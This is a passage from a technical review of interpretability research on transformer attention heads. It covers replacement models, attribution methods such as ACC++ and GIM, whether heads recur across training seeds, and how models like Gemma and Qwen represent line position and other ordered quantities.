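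A Lorsa head's OV circuit has only one output direction, so it can't rotate anything. If an original head rotates a plane, Lorsa needs at least two heads to reproduce it, and the rotation is visible only when we look at them together. Lorsa's QK circuits keep as many dimensions as the original heads have, so they can contain rotations. When He et al. used fewer dimensions there, performance dropped significantly. This is consistent with Anthropic's difficulties with single directions, but neither result shows that the extra dimensions hold rotations.

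Lorsa uses about eight times as many parameters per layer as the original attention. To save parameters, groups of Lorsa heads share a QK circuit, which makes each head harder to interpret on its own. Most of the heads are inactive. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) sharply reduced the number of inactive heads by starting training inside the subspaces that the original heads use, with query and key weights copied from those heads.

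He and colleagues tested mainly whether people could understand the Lorsa heads. In 24 comparisons with sparse autoencoder features, using an automated score, Lorsa did better in six, worse in three and about the same in 15. They also recovered known types of head, such as induction heads, and confirmed by ablation that particular Lorsa heads affect particular tasks. These tests don't show whether attention in a Lorsa layer has the same causes as in the original layer. Lorsa's QK circuits aren't simply copies of the original ones, so anyone who finds a twist in a Lorsa head would still need to check for it in the original weights.

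Lorsa replaces only the attention layers. In February 2026 the Fudan group introduced complete replacement models, according to the project page of its software library, OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*. These combine Lorsa with transcoders, so that interpretable parts replace both kinds of layer. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets anyone generate the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. Lorsa heads appear as nodes, each with the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to its attention. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced the tool in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* but gave no faithfulness figures. Such figures matter because Lorsa and the transcoders both introduce errors, and Anthropic's team had abandoned its own attention substitutes for this purpose because of accumulated error.

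Another option is to train the model further so that most attention weights become zero, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes. Explaining 90% of the influence along a graph's edges then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. But the explanation applies to the retrained model, which may not compare positions in the same way as the original.

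### Signals without a substitute

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces attention in the original model rather than in a trained substitute. Its method, ACC++, improves on attention-causal communication (ACC), which Franco and Crovella introduced in 2025. Both methods look for the small parts of the residual stream that make a head attend to a given position.

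ACC++ first splits the stream vector at the query position into the token embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP layers. It then projects each of these components onto each singular direction of the head's QK matrix. Each projection is a candidate signal. The method ranks the candidates by their effect on the attention weight and removes them one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold. It does the same on the key side, then repeats the procedure for the earlier heads that produced the signals.

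Suppose three signals contribute 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to a newline's score of 2, the only other position scores 0, and the attention threshold is 0.6. Removing the first signal lowers the newline's attention from 0.88 to 0.69. Removing the second as well lowers it to 0.55, which is below the threshold, so the method stops and keeps these two signals. A signal that raised every position's score equally would not change the attention weights, so the method would not select it. The older ACC approximated attention with a linear measure and included many unnecessary components. The table compares the two methods on indirect object identification.

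| Model | Nodes: ACC | Nodes: ACC++ | Edges: ACC | Edges: ACC++ | Interpretable ACC++ signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

The last column gives the share of signals for which a language model's short description fitted the strongest examples better than random text. This is a weak test, and Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive.

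ACC++ takes little compute because it needs only one run of the model per prompt. It handles rotary embeddings by first applying the position-dependent rotations to the stream vectors, which leaves one fixed QK matrix per head. However, it doesn't trace what made an MLP layer send a signal, and its threshold comes from a rule of thumb.

The signals the method selects are causal for attention by construction, because it keeps removing signals until the attention falls. Two more informative checks show that the circuits overlap well with those earlier researchers found by patching, and that removing selected signals often affects the model's task performance while barely changing the stream. Neither check concerns rotations. If a head rotates a plane without stretching it, the singular directions within that plane are arbitrary, so researchers would have to examine the selected signals together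 to see the rotation.

ACC++ also showed that a head can receive very different signals on different prompts, which a list of heads would hide. In GPT-2 Small, head 9 in layer 9 helps to copy the right name, the one that isn't repeated, whether it comes first or second in the opening clause. But the signals the head receives differ so much between the two orders that their cosine similarity is negative. When the right name comes second, several earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, whereas when it comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A geometric description of a head's inputs on one sentence pattern may therefore not hold on another, even if the head does the same job in both.

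*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) presents UNPACK, a method that also uses a single run of the original model. It starts from the predicted token and passes credit backwards through heads and MLP layers to the input. In GPT-2 Small, it recovered three known connections between heads and correctly identified whether each one works through queries, keys or values. Its simplest version treats the query as fixed, so in a boundary head it would credit the line width and miss the character count. A fuller version covers queries and values too, but gives each of the three routes a weight of one third by convention rather than measurement.

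### When the softmax hides a score

An intervention's effect can stay hidden even when attention is allowed to respond. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) describes a head that gives three positions weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, where the values are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. If we ablate either of the first two scores, the softmax moves that position's attention to the other, which has the same value, and the output is still 1. The output changes only if we ablate both, so neither score would seem to matter if we tested them one at a time.

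Gradients have the same blind spot. If $g_j$ is the effect of position $j$'s weight on the output, the gradient for its score is

$$A_j\Big(g_j-\sum_k A_k\,g_k\Big)$$

When all the positions with substantial weights have the same effect, the two terms in the brackets nearly cancel.

GIM (gradient interaction modifications) changes the gradient calculation without changing the model's output. It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which spreads attention more evenly. With scores of 4, 4 and 0, the third position gets 0.9% of the attention at a temperature of 1 and 6.3% at a temperature of 2. Because the third position has a different value from the first two, this increase in its attention makes their gradients at least three times as large.

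GIM makes two other changes. When two quantities multiply, as in 3 × 4 = 12, the usual calculation credits each of them with the full 12, so GIM halves the gradient to give each 6. It also deliberately freezes normalisation, because after an ablation normalisation enlarges whatever is left, which makes the missing part look less important. The freeze is useful for measuring how much a component contributed while it was there, but not for predicting what happens when we remove it, since that prediction has to include the rescaling.

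Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and on six datasets. They removed the parts GIM ranked highest, which should change the output a lot, and separately those it ranked lowest, which should change it little. They report that GIM was significantly more faithful than the other gradient-based methods. They chose the temperature using one of the seven models and two of the datasets, so the results for that model on those datasets aren't fully independent. GIM also takes little compute, since there is no substitute to train. However, it produces only importance scores, so it can help find a head that matters but not show whether the head rotates anything.

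The same redundancy could affect tests of line-breaking. The two finished lines in the aluminum passage have similar lengths, so a boundary head that attended to both newlines might copy similar information from each. Lowering one score would then hardly change the head's output. Researchers would need to lower both scores together before concluding that the comparison doesn't matter.

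## Whether the pattern returns when the model is retrained

Gurnee and colleagues found the twist in one trained network, Claude 3.5 Haiku. If Anthropic retrained it on the same data from a different random starting point, the new network would probably break lines about as well, but it might use different heads or no rotation. Retraining a model of that size is expensive, so the evidence comes from small models that researchers have trained many times.

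### What could be the same

Each network's residual stream has its own arbitrary orientation, so we first need to know which properties of a head don't depend on it. Suppose someone rotates every stream vector $x$ to $Qx$. To keep the outputs the same, each layer has to undo the rotation when it reads and apply it again when it writes, so a head's OV map changes from $T$ to

$$T'=QTQ^{\top}$$

If $T$ turns one plane by 30 degrees, $T'$ turns some other plane by 30 degrees, even though the entries of the two matrices may look nothing alike. Applying $T'$ twice gives $QT^2Q^{\top}$, so Feng and Li's score for scaled idempotence doesn't change. Researchers can therefore compare the score between separately trained models without aligning them. Attention weights and the angles between stream vectors also stay the same.

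*SliceGPT* (2024) proves that such a rotation leaves the output unchanged in transformers that normalise a vector by dividing it by a measure of its length. GPT-2 and Pythia first subtract the average of the vector's entries, which breaks this symmetry because rotating before the subtraction gives a different result from rotating after it. For example, subtracting the average from (3, 1) gives (1, −1), which a 90-degree rotation turns into (1, 1). Rotating (3, 1) first gives (−1, 3), and subtracting the average then gives (−2, 2). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the subtraction treats the direction in which all entries are equal differently from other directions. *SliceGPT* restores the symmetry by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices.

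Reordering the heads in a layer also leaves the layer's output unchanged, because the layer adds up the heads' outputs. GPT-2 Small's 12 heads per layer have about 479 million possible orders, so "head 1 in layer 5" doesn't identify the same head in a model trained with another seed. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) points out that within a head, only the product $W_OW_V$ is identifiable, not its two factors.

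We can ignore differences that come from these symmetries, but two seeds may differ in other ways too. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five ways in which components of two networks can correspond. The table applies them to Haiku's boundary heads.

| Correspondence | What we would look for in a retrained Haiku |
|---|---|
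| Functional | A head that matches each character count to a slightly larger line width |
| Positional | Such a head at a similar depth |
| Developmental | Such a head appearing after a similar amount of training |
| Relational | Such a head using the output of heads that count characters and measure lines |
| Configurational | Weights with a similar geometry |

A network could pass some of these tests and fail others. Trott ran two of them, position and development, on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds of each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. At 16 points in training, he measured how much attention each head paid to the previous token in ten English stories. In all four sizes, strong previous-token attention tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve for all the models, with the training step as its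 only input, explained 95% of the variation in the highest score. Some of that fit is expected, because every model starts low and ends high. The position of these heads varied considerably more than their development, especially between sizes. Larger models developed them earlier and more strongly.

Attending to the previous token is about the simplest thing a head can do, and it helps with many predictions, so we should expect it to return with every training seed. Trott also notes that an attention pattern alone doesn't establish a head's function.

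### Matching heads by where they attend

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues compared every head instead of one type. They trained 26 configurations of small GPT-style models. Twenty-four had 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLP layers, and used one of two training algorithms. The other two were versions of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. They trained each of the 24 with 50 random seeds and each GPT-2 version with 5, for a total of 1,210 networks.

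To score a head, they took its attention patterns on 100 short passages written by ChatGPT. They compared these with the patterns of every head in the same layer of another seed, kept the best match, and averaged the result over all the other seeds:

$$S_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\ \max_{j}\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\!\big(A_i(p),\,A^{(n)}_j(p)\big)$$

Here $A_i(p)$ is the attention pattern of head $i$ on passage $p$, written as one list of numbers, and $A^{(n)}_j(p)$ is the pattern of head $j$ in seed $n$. The order of the heads doesn't matter because of the maximum. But two heads can have the same best match, so a high average doesn't mean that the heads in the two layers correspond one to one.

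In a model with 8 layers and 8 heads per layer, the average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose towards the final layer. When the team allowed matches in any layer, the scores rose only slightly. Most heads still matched a head at a similar depth, though heads in the middle layers often matched one in a neighbouring layer.

### How much agreement comes free

A score of 0.70 sounds like a fairly good match, but we need to know what unrelated heads would score. Heads in many language models put much of their attention on the first token, whatever the text. Suppose two heads both do this and each puts the rest of its attention on a position that the other ignores. Their patterns are then still similar:

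| Attention on the first token | Cosine between the two patterns |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.94 |
| 90% | 0.99 |

So two heads could score about 0.70 just because each puts 60% of its attention on the first token, even if they have nothing else in common. Bali and colleagues don't correct for this. They do report that heads within one network resemble each other most in the early and late layers, where stability across seeds is also highest. A common default pattern that raised the scores would explain this, but so would heads that really have the same function. It would help to leave out the first token, rescale the remaining weights, and compare each head's best match with its average match. Researchers could also sort heads by function first. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for example, uses separate measures for attention to the first token, attention to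 the previous token and induction.

Prompt length has a similar problem. The team cut 20 passages to lengths from 5 to 50 words and found that stability fell sharply as the passages got longer, which they attribute to more varied interactions between tokens. But some of the fall could be arithmetic. Take one head that always attends to the first token and another that spreads its attention evenly over everything so far. For a passage of $n$ tokens, the cosine between their patterns is

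$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n\right)}$$

The overlap between the two heads is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50, although neither head's behavior has changed. Any two heads overlap a lot when there are few tokens to choose from.

For geometric transforms, the bigger limitation is that the score covers only attention patterns, so it misses everything in the OV circuit. A rotation in a QK circuit affects attention, but only on text where the head uses it. The 100 passages were varied openings of stories, emails, code and so on, and the team didn't design them to fill lines of a known width. A boundary head could therefore match well across seeds on these passages and still have a different offset, or none, on wrapped text.

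### Depth, weight decay and importance

The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. In the models with 8 and 12 layers, the least stable layer was usually between 40% and 80% of the way through the model.

The training algorithm also affected stability. The study compared Adam with AdamW, which differs in how it applies weight decay, a slight shrinking of the weights at every step. AdamW made heads clearly more stable in all the attention-only models and in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLP layers, but the gains were small in the shallower models with MLP layers. Prediction quality hardly changed, so two training recipes can produce models that predict about equally well but differ in how reproducible their heads are.

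Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. They report a correlation between query weight size and stability for each configuration, but the eight for two-layer models are uninformative because a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1. The other 18 range from −0.03 to −0.96. AdamW reduced both the instability and the size of the heads' outputs, which is consistent with growing weights causing instability but doesn't prove it.

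The team also set each head's output to zero in turn and measured how much worse the model predicted text. They conclude that unstable heads matter more in deeper layers, which would make findings about important heads harder to transfer. The evidence is weak, however. They describe the correlations within each layer as small and somewhat noisy, and in a layer of eight heads, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 in size to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

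The residual stream was consistently more stable than the heads. The team measured the stream's stability with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among one network's vectors with those among another's, so rotating either stream doesn't change the score. The stream and head scores aren't on the same scale, however, because CKA compares whole layers, while each head is matched with a single head in the other network. The stream also includes the original token vectors, which carry much the same information in every seed. Still, we would expect stable streams and less stable heads if different seeds reach similar totals in different ways.

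### One rotation between two networks

If the streams of two seeds differ mainly in orientation, a single rotation should line them up. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested this on nine seeds of Pythia-70m, which has six layers and a 512-dimensional stream. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher, and no one else appears to have repeated the test.

McCann ran the same text through two seeds and collected their stream vectors in two matrices, $A_1$ and $A_2$, with one row per token. He then found the rotation that brings the second as close as possible to the first:

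$$R=\arg\min_{O^{\top}O=I}\ \|A_2O-A_1\|$$

To test the fit, he trained a sparse autoencoder on seed 1 and applied it to the other eight seeds. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds their stream vectors. A value of 1 means a perfect rebuild, 0 means no better than always guessing the average vector, and a negative value means worse than that.

| Pythia-70m, ranges over places in the network | Without rotation | With rotation |
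|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average correlation of a feature's activity in the two seeds | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

The ranges show how the results vary between seven places in the network and are not confidence intervals. All the comparisons include the network trained with seed 1, so an oddity in that network would affect them all.

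The good reconstruction in the first row may show only that the rotation lined up the directions in which the vectors vary most. As a control, McCann took a small network trained on bracket sequences and replaced its stream vectors with random noise that had the same average and correlations between dimensions. The autoencoder rebuilt the noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, almost as well as it rebuilt rotated vectors from another seed, at 0.98 to 0.99. The feature correlations are a better test, because they require the same feature to be active on the same tokens. The rotation improves them a lot, but they remain far from 1.

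The rotation itself looks random. For any rotation in $d$ dimensions, the squared distance from the identity is

$$\|R-I\|^2=2d-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$$

The trace, $\mathrm{tr}(R)$, is the sum of the diagonal entries. It is close to zero for a random rotation, so the distance should be about $\sqrt{1024}$, or 32. Over 56 comparisons, the average was 31.99, and the middle 80% fell between 31.94 and 32.03, so the seeds seem to share no preferred axes. But fitting a rotation to two unrelated sets of vectors would also give a random-looking result, so evidence that $R$ is the right map has to come from what it transfers.

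McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each seed and found that features in different seeds pointed in nearly the same directions without any rotation to align them, which is hard to reconcile with a random rotation between seeds. The average best-match cosines were 0.91 to 0.93, while the best match among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.16. He concludes that the autoencoders write in matching directions but read in different ones. A useful check is whether the autoencoders all started from the same random directions and moved little during training, which would produce the high cosines without any shared features.

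### What the rotation does not carry over

McCann also says that the rotation transfers steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour. But the experiments he describes apply these vectors to the other seeds without rotating them. In Pythia, three vectors made on seed 1 (for sentiment, names and the size of numbers) changed the other seeds' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed seed 1's own. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but he measured only the size of the change, not its direction. A vector that disrupts the other network would give the same result. The experiment suggests that unrotated vectors transfer badly, but it did not test whether rotated ones transfer well.

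The bracket network is more informative about attention heads. It has two layers with four heads each, and McCann trained it from five seeds, giving the later four the first seed's input and output weights so that only the interior could differ. He searched for the best alignment of the weights, allowing heads to change places and their internal dimensions to rotate. The aligned networks behaved almost identically, but their weights still differed by hundreds of times the limit he had set in advance. He also removed each head and MLP layer in turn, and the damage in the first network correlated with the damage in the others at only 0.52 to 0.69. So a rotation can line up two networks' streams even when the heads that write to them differ in importance between the networks.

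To check whether a particular transform returns, researchers could convert a head's OV map to the other network's coordinate frame, using the formula for $T'$, and look for a head there that transforms the same vectors in the same way. McCann's Pythia experiments compare activations and don't include this step.

They would also have to choose the two networks' checkpoints carefully, because the residual stream rotates during training. In one layer of one Pythia seed, an autoencoder trained at step 3,000 had an explained variance of −0.86 on the finished network, which rose to 0.73 after a fitted rotation. That rotation's distance from the identity was 16.81, which corresponds to an average cosine of 0.72 between a direction and its rotated version, or roughly 44 degrees.

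### The same update from different heads

The stream receives only the sum of the heads' outputs, and different heads can produce the same sum. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) examines this kind of sum in a setting where theory specifies the right answer. Several hidden processes run side by side and jointly produce each token, and a transformer can track each process in its own perpendicular part of the stream. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* examines whether the heads also divide the work by process. They don't have to, because the theory fixes how the stream's record of each process must change at every token, which constrains only the heads' combined contribution. One head may serve one process, several may share a process, or one may contribute to several. Which of these happens depends on the statistics of the processes, the number of heads and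 the course of training.

Suppose that, to update one process, a layer must bring in 0.6 of a signal from the previous token and 0.2 of the signal from two tokens back.

| | Attention one place back | Attention two places back | Strength of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1, head A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Network 1, head B | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Network 2, head C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Network 2, head D | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

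In network 2, the two heads bring in 0.5 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.6 from one place back and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from two places back, the same as in network 1. Under the stability score of Bali and colleagues, head A matches D perfectly, but head B's best match is C, with a cosine of only 0.71. One could conclude from the score that part of the mechanism had changed, although the layer computes the same thing.

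*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* proposes a remedy called effective subspace attention. This measure combines the heads' attention patterns with what their OV circuits write into the part of the stream that belongs to one process. In the example, it gives 0.6 and 0.2 for both networks. To use it, researchers must know which part of the stream to look at, which is easy in an artificial task and much harder in a language model.

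*Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) derives the same freedom for a small model with three heads and three features. If $c_{hj}$ is head $h$'s contribution to feature $j$, the training objective depends only on the totals

$$w_j=\sum_h c_{hj}$$

There is one best value for each total, but the objective doesn't favour any particular way of dividing it among the heads.

Both results concern simple models, and real training might still favour a tidy division between heads. There is some evidence that it doesn't always. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits a trained language model's weight matrices into simpler parts and finds that most of the query and key parts have nonzero weights in every head of the layer. The paper treats this as weak evidence of shared computation, since a nonzero weight may have very little effect. However, some functions, such as induction, do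 repeatedly end up in recognisable heads.

Retraining could plausibly change how Haiku's boundary heads divide their work, because about three of them together produce the curve for the characters remaining. Another seed could produce an equally good curve from four heads, or from three with different offsets. The curve would then have returned without the individual rotations. A fair comparison would therefore start with the summed output of the set and look at single heads only afterwards.

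### When the counting curve forms

A pattern that appears late in training, or depends on small details of the starting weights, might not return reliably. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari followed a small transformer as it learned to break lines in synthetic text. Its performance improved in a sudden phase change, mainly because a curve appeared on which the character counts lie in order. The curve became useful as it formed. Early in training, removing the subspace for the count had no effect, but removing it later did more and more damage to line-break prediction.

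This is good evidence about counting but not about the twist, because all the text had the same line width. The network could learn to break lines at one fixed count without comparing the count with a width. To test whether the twist returns, someone could train the same small model from many seeds on text with many widths and measure the offset between counts and widths in each trained model.

The weights changed in a way that Chaudhari identifies as escape from a saddle, a region where the loss is nearly flat but curves downwards in some direction. A model with only two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how this works. Suppose their product should be 1, so that the loss is $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$, and both weights start at a small value $\alpha$. Each weight's rate of change is proportional to the other weight, so at first neither moves much, and then both grow quickly. In continuous time, the product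 reaches one half at

$$t=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1-\alpha^2}{\alpha^2}$$

This gives 2.3 for $\alpha=0.1$, 4.6 for 0.01 and 6.9 for 0.001. Chaudhari found the same tendency in the transformer, where smaller starting weights slowed the phase change. The small model's downward curvature is temporary, as the transformer's was, and is gone by the time both weights reach 1. If both weights had started slightly below zero, they would both have ended at −1, which gives the same product. The starting point affects both how long learning takes and which of several equivalent solutions the model reaches.

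A model's performance can improve suddenly even when its heads change gradually. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes experiments by Singh and colleagues in which many heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour, and their combined effect produced the abrupt change in performance. Researchers looking for the moment a boundary head appears may therefore find several heads that each develop part of its function over a long period.

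Further training can also change the curve, so two copies of one network can have differently shaped curves if their later training differs, even though they share a seed. In Llama-3.1-8B, Todd and colleagues found that the average vectors for the counts form a rough helix, with two components that turn as the count grows and a third that rises almost steadily. They then trained small add-ons to the network, one on line-breaking and another on the shape of the curve. The second brought the curve closest to the intended helix, with an $R^2$ of 0.93.

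## Whether the pattern appears in other model families

Researchers have also looked for parts of Haiku's mechanism in other model families, such as Gemma and Qwen. Different tests can support different claims. A modest claim is that the other model also does the task, such as breaking lines at the right width. A stronger claim is that it represents the relevant quantity on a curve. The claim closest to the Haiku result is that its attention heads transform that curve as Haiku's do, so that a head matches each character count to a slightly larger line width.

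Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. For example, a model can represent a count almost perfectly and still fail to use it. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) reports that linear probes can read a count from the internal vectors of four models with an $R^2$ above 0.99. Yet before any repair, Qwen3-14B correctly answered only 24.5% of counting questions asked in ordinary language.

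### Line-breaking in open models

In February 2026, T-Tech tested the first two claims on openly available models. They took 1,000 web documents without newlines, wrapped them at 150 characters, and checked whether each model's most likely next token was a newline wherever a line should end. Tokenizers differ in how they store newlines, so T-Tech accepted any token containing one. They also trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the number of characters since the last newline.

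| Model | Newline accuracy | Best probe $R^2$ | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (four sizes) | 0.36 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 | 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (whole family) | 0.49 | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.79 | 5 |

The Gemma 2 models scored 71% to 78%. Size alone doesn't explain the differences between models, since GPT-2 XL reached only 19.7% and the much smaller Pythia-410m reached 63.8%. T-Tech suspect that the training data matter more, especially how much wrapped text a model has seen. That's plausible, but GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in other ways, and nobody has trained one architecture on both datasets to check. Accuracy was measured only where a newline is due, so a model that predicted newlines everywhere would score 100%.

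The probe scores don't follow the accuracy closely. The two Pythia models have nearly the same $R^2$, but the larger one is almost twice as accurate. Gemma-3-4B has a low $R^2$, although every model in its family predicts most newlines correctly. A model can represent the count well and still score low, because a linear probe depends on a direction along which the count rises steadily. If a model placed the counts evenly around one full circle with no noise, the best linear probe would have an $R^2$ of only $6/\pi^2$, or about 0.61, even though each count had its own point.

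The best layer was never one of the first two, whereas in Haiku a probe already reaches 0.985 after layer 1. The models may really differ, but that is hard to tell from text with a single line width. If every line is about 150 characters long, the characters so far and the characters remaining add up to about 150, so a probe for one also works for the other. The probe at layer 11 of Gemma-2-9B may therefore be measuring the distance to the line end, which Haiku computes only after it has the count. Gurnee and colleagues could separate the two quantities because they wrapped their text at 28 different widths.

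### What a period of 155 characters means

T-Tech also averaged the internal vectors for each position in the line and plotted the averages with PCA. The first three components account for 94% to 98% of the variance of these averages in the models other than GPT-2. The points trace smooth curves in the models with good probe scores. The team measured each point's angle in the plane of the first two components and fitted a straight line to the angles to get the curve's period, the number of characters per full turn.

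| Model | Direction | Steps in that direction | Fitted period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Counterclockwise | 99% | 154.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Counterclockwise | 98% | 154.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Clockwise | 80% | 155.1 |
| GPT-2 | Clockwise | 58% | 177.1 |

PCA leaves the sign of each component arbitrary. Flipping the second component turns every point $(x, y)$ into $(x, -y)$, which makes a clockwise curve counterclockwise. The opposite directions T-Tech found are therefore not evidence for their conclusion that the direction of the helix depends on the model. The share of steps in the same direction is more useful because flipping a component doesn't change it. In GPT-2, that share is only slightly above half.

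The period of almost exactly 155 in three families is weaker evidence of a common mechanism than it seems, because the lines are 150 characters long and any curve that makes roughly one turn over 150 positions will have a period near 150. When we apply the same procedure to the waves that PCA finds in a random walk of this length, all the steps go in the same direction, the period is about 180, and the straight line fits the angles with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.983 for Llama.

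Wrapping the same text at 75 characters and plotting it on the original axes would help show what the model tracks. Each character count would keep its old position if the model tracks characters, but the curve would stretch to fill the whole turn again if the model tracks something closer to the fraction of the line it has completed.

The features are better evidence for a resemblance to Haiku. Using openly available dictionaries, T-Tech found features that respond most at particular positions, such as one in Llama that peaks near 62 characters and one in Gemma-2-9B that peaks near 69. The peaks of the top 20 features in each dictionary cover almost the whole line. The directions of the selected features are enough to reproduce most of the curve in Llama and Gemma-2-9B, but the match is looser in GPT-2. These features are much like Haiku's ten overlapping count features.

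T-Tech's results support the claims about behaviour and representation in several model families. But they didn't analyse any attention heads, so their results don't show how those models compare a count with a width.

### Brackets, indentation, tables and magnitudes

Bassi and Tomar looked at attention heads, but for other quantities. Their July 2026 workshop paper covers four ordinal tasks, whose values have a natural order, in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B.

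| Task | Values | Text | Best probe result on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | Code and synthetic brackets | 53–57% |
| Python indentation | 0–5 | Code | 94–95% |
| Table position | Rows 0–14, columns 0–8 | Synthetic tables | Rows 75–82%, columns 98–100% |
| Numeric magnitude | 0–8 (powers of ten) | Web text | $R^2$ of 0.54–0.69 |

Bassi and Tomar averaged the internal vectors for each value and counted the principal components needed to capture 90% of the variance. Bracket depth and table columns needed only one at middle to late layers, indentation needed two or three, and numeric magnitude needed four or five and showed no clear order. They interpret bracket depth and table columns as the kind of one-dimensional curve that exists in Haiku.

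This is doubtful for brackets. In the plotted layer of Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, while the average for depth 0 points in a different direction. When one point lies far from a tight cluster, the first component captures most of the variance whether or not the points in the cluster are in order. The bracket probes also reach at least 99% accuracy on their training data but only 53–57% on new data, which is well above chance (9%) but suggests that they learned shortcuts. The two researchers attribute the drop to correlations between particular bracket tokens and depths in the training data.

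They also propose that bracket depth is easy because a model can compute it from the token itself. This is hard to accept as a general explanation, because an opening bracket can be the same token at depth 1 and at depth 5. To compute the depth, a model has to track the earlier brackets, much as it has to add up earlier token lengths to compute a character count.

### Three scores for a head

To find heads that change the geometry, Bassi and Tomar take the average vector $\bar h_v$ for each value $v$ and multiply it by a head's query matrix:

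$$\bar q_v = W_Q\,\bar h_v$$

They then compute three scores:

- The **twist score** compares distances before and after this step. If $d_{\text{resid}}$ lists the distances between all pairs of $\bar h_v$, and $d_Q$ lists the distances between the same pairs of $\bar q_v$, the score is $1-\mathrm{corr}(d_{\text{resid}}, d_Q)$. It is 0 if the distances keep their proportions and can go up to 2.
- The **alignment score** is the share of the variance of the $\bar q_v$ that lies along their first principal component. It is 1 if they all lie on a straight line.
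- The **ordinality score** is the rank correlation, ignoring its sign, between the values and their positions along that component. It is 1 if the values are in perfect order.

The table gives the highest twist score of any head in each model.

| Task | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Indentation | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Table rows | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
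| Numeric magnitude | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.72 |

Indentation is the most striking case. Qwen's highest twist score is 0.80, and its high-twist heads mostly keep the indentation levels in order, with ordinality scores of at least 0.77. For numeric magnitude, the highest twist score is nearly as large, but the ordinality scores are at most 0.23. Bassi and Tomar call the indentation case coherent and the numeric case incoherent, and conclude that a high twist score alone doesn't show a useful computation.

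The order in the indentation case is less certain than it looks because there are only six levels. About one in ten random orders of six items has a rank correlation of at least 0.77 in either direction, so a single head with that score would be weak evidence. Several such heads are more convincing, but they aren't independent tests because they all start from similar average vectors.

The paper describes Qwen's maximum twist as 4 to 10 times higher than Gemma's on indentation and numeric magnitude, but the scores in the table give ratios of only 2.4 to 3.8. On table rows, the maximums hardly differ. Qwen has more heads than either Gemma model, which tends to raise its maximum, but this can't fully explain the gap. The maximum is about 5 to 8 times the average in all three models, so Qwen's average must be higher too.

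Bassi and Tomar suggest that Qwen's rotary position embeddings might be responsible, but Gemma 2 also uses rotary embeddings, and the formula for the score leaves out the rotation by position. Another possible cause is an outlier, a single level whose average lies far from the others. On indentation, the share of variance in the first component of Qwen's stream jumps to nearly 100% at middle layers, while in the Gemma models it stays between 45% and 65%. An outlier would dominate the distances in the stream, so a head whose query matrix discards the direction separating it from the other levels would get a high twist score without rearranging those levels. Recomputing the scores without the most distant level would test this explanation.

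None of the three models has a head whose twist score ranks in the top 20 for all four tasks.

### A pure rotation has a twist score of zero

The name "twist score" suggests that it measures what Haiku's boundary heads do, but it measures something else. A rotation $R$ preserves every distance:

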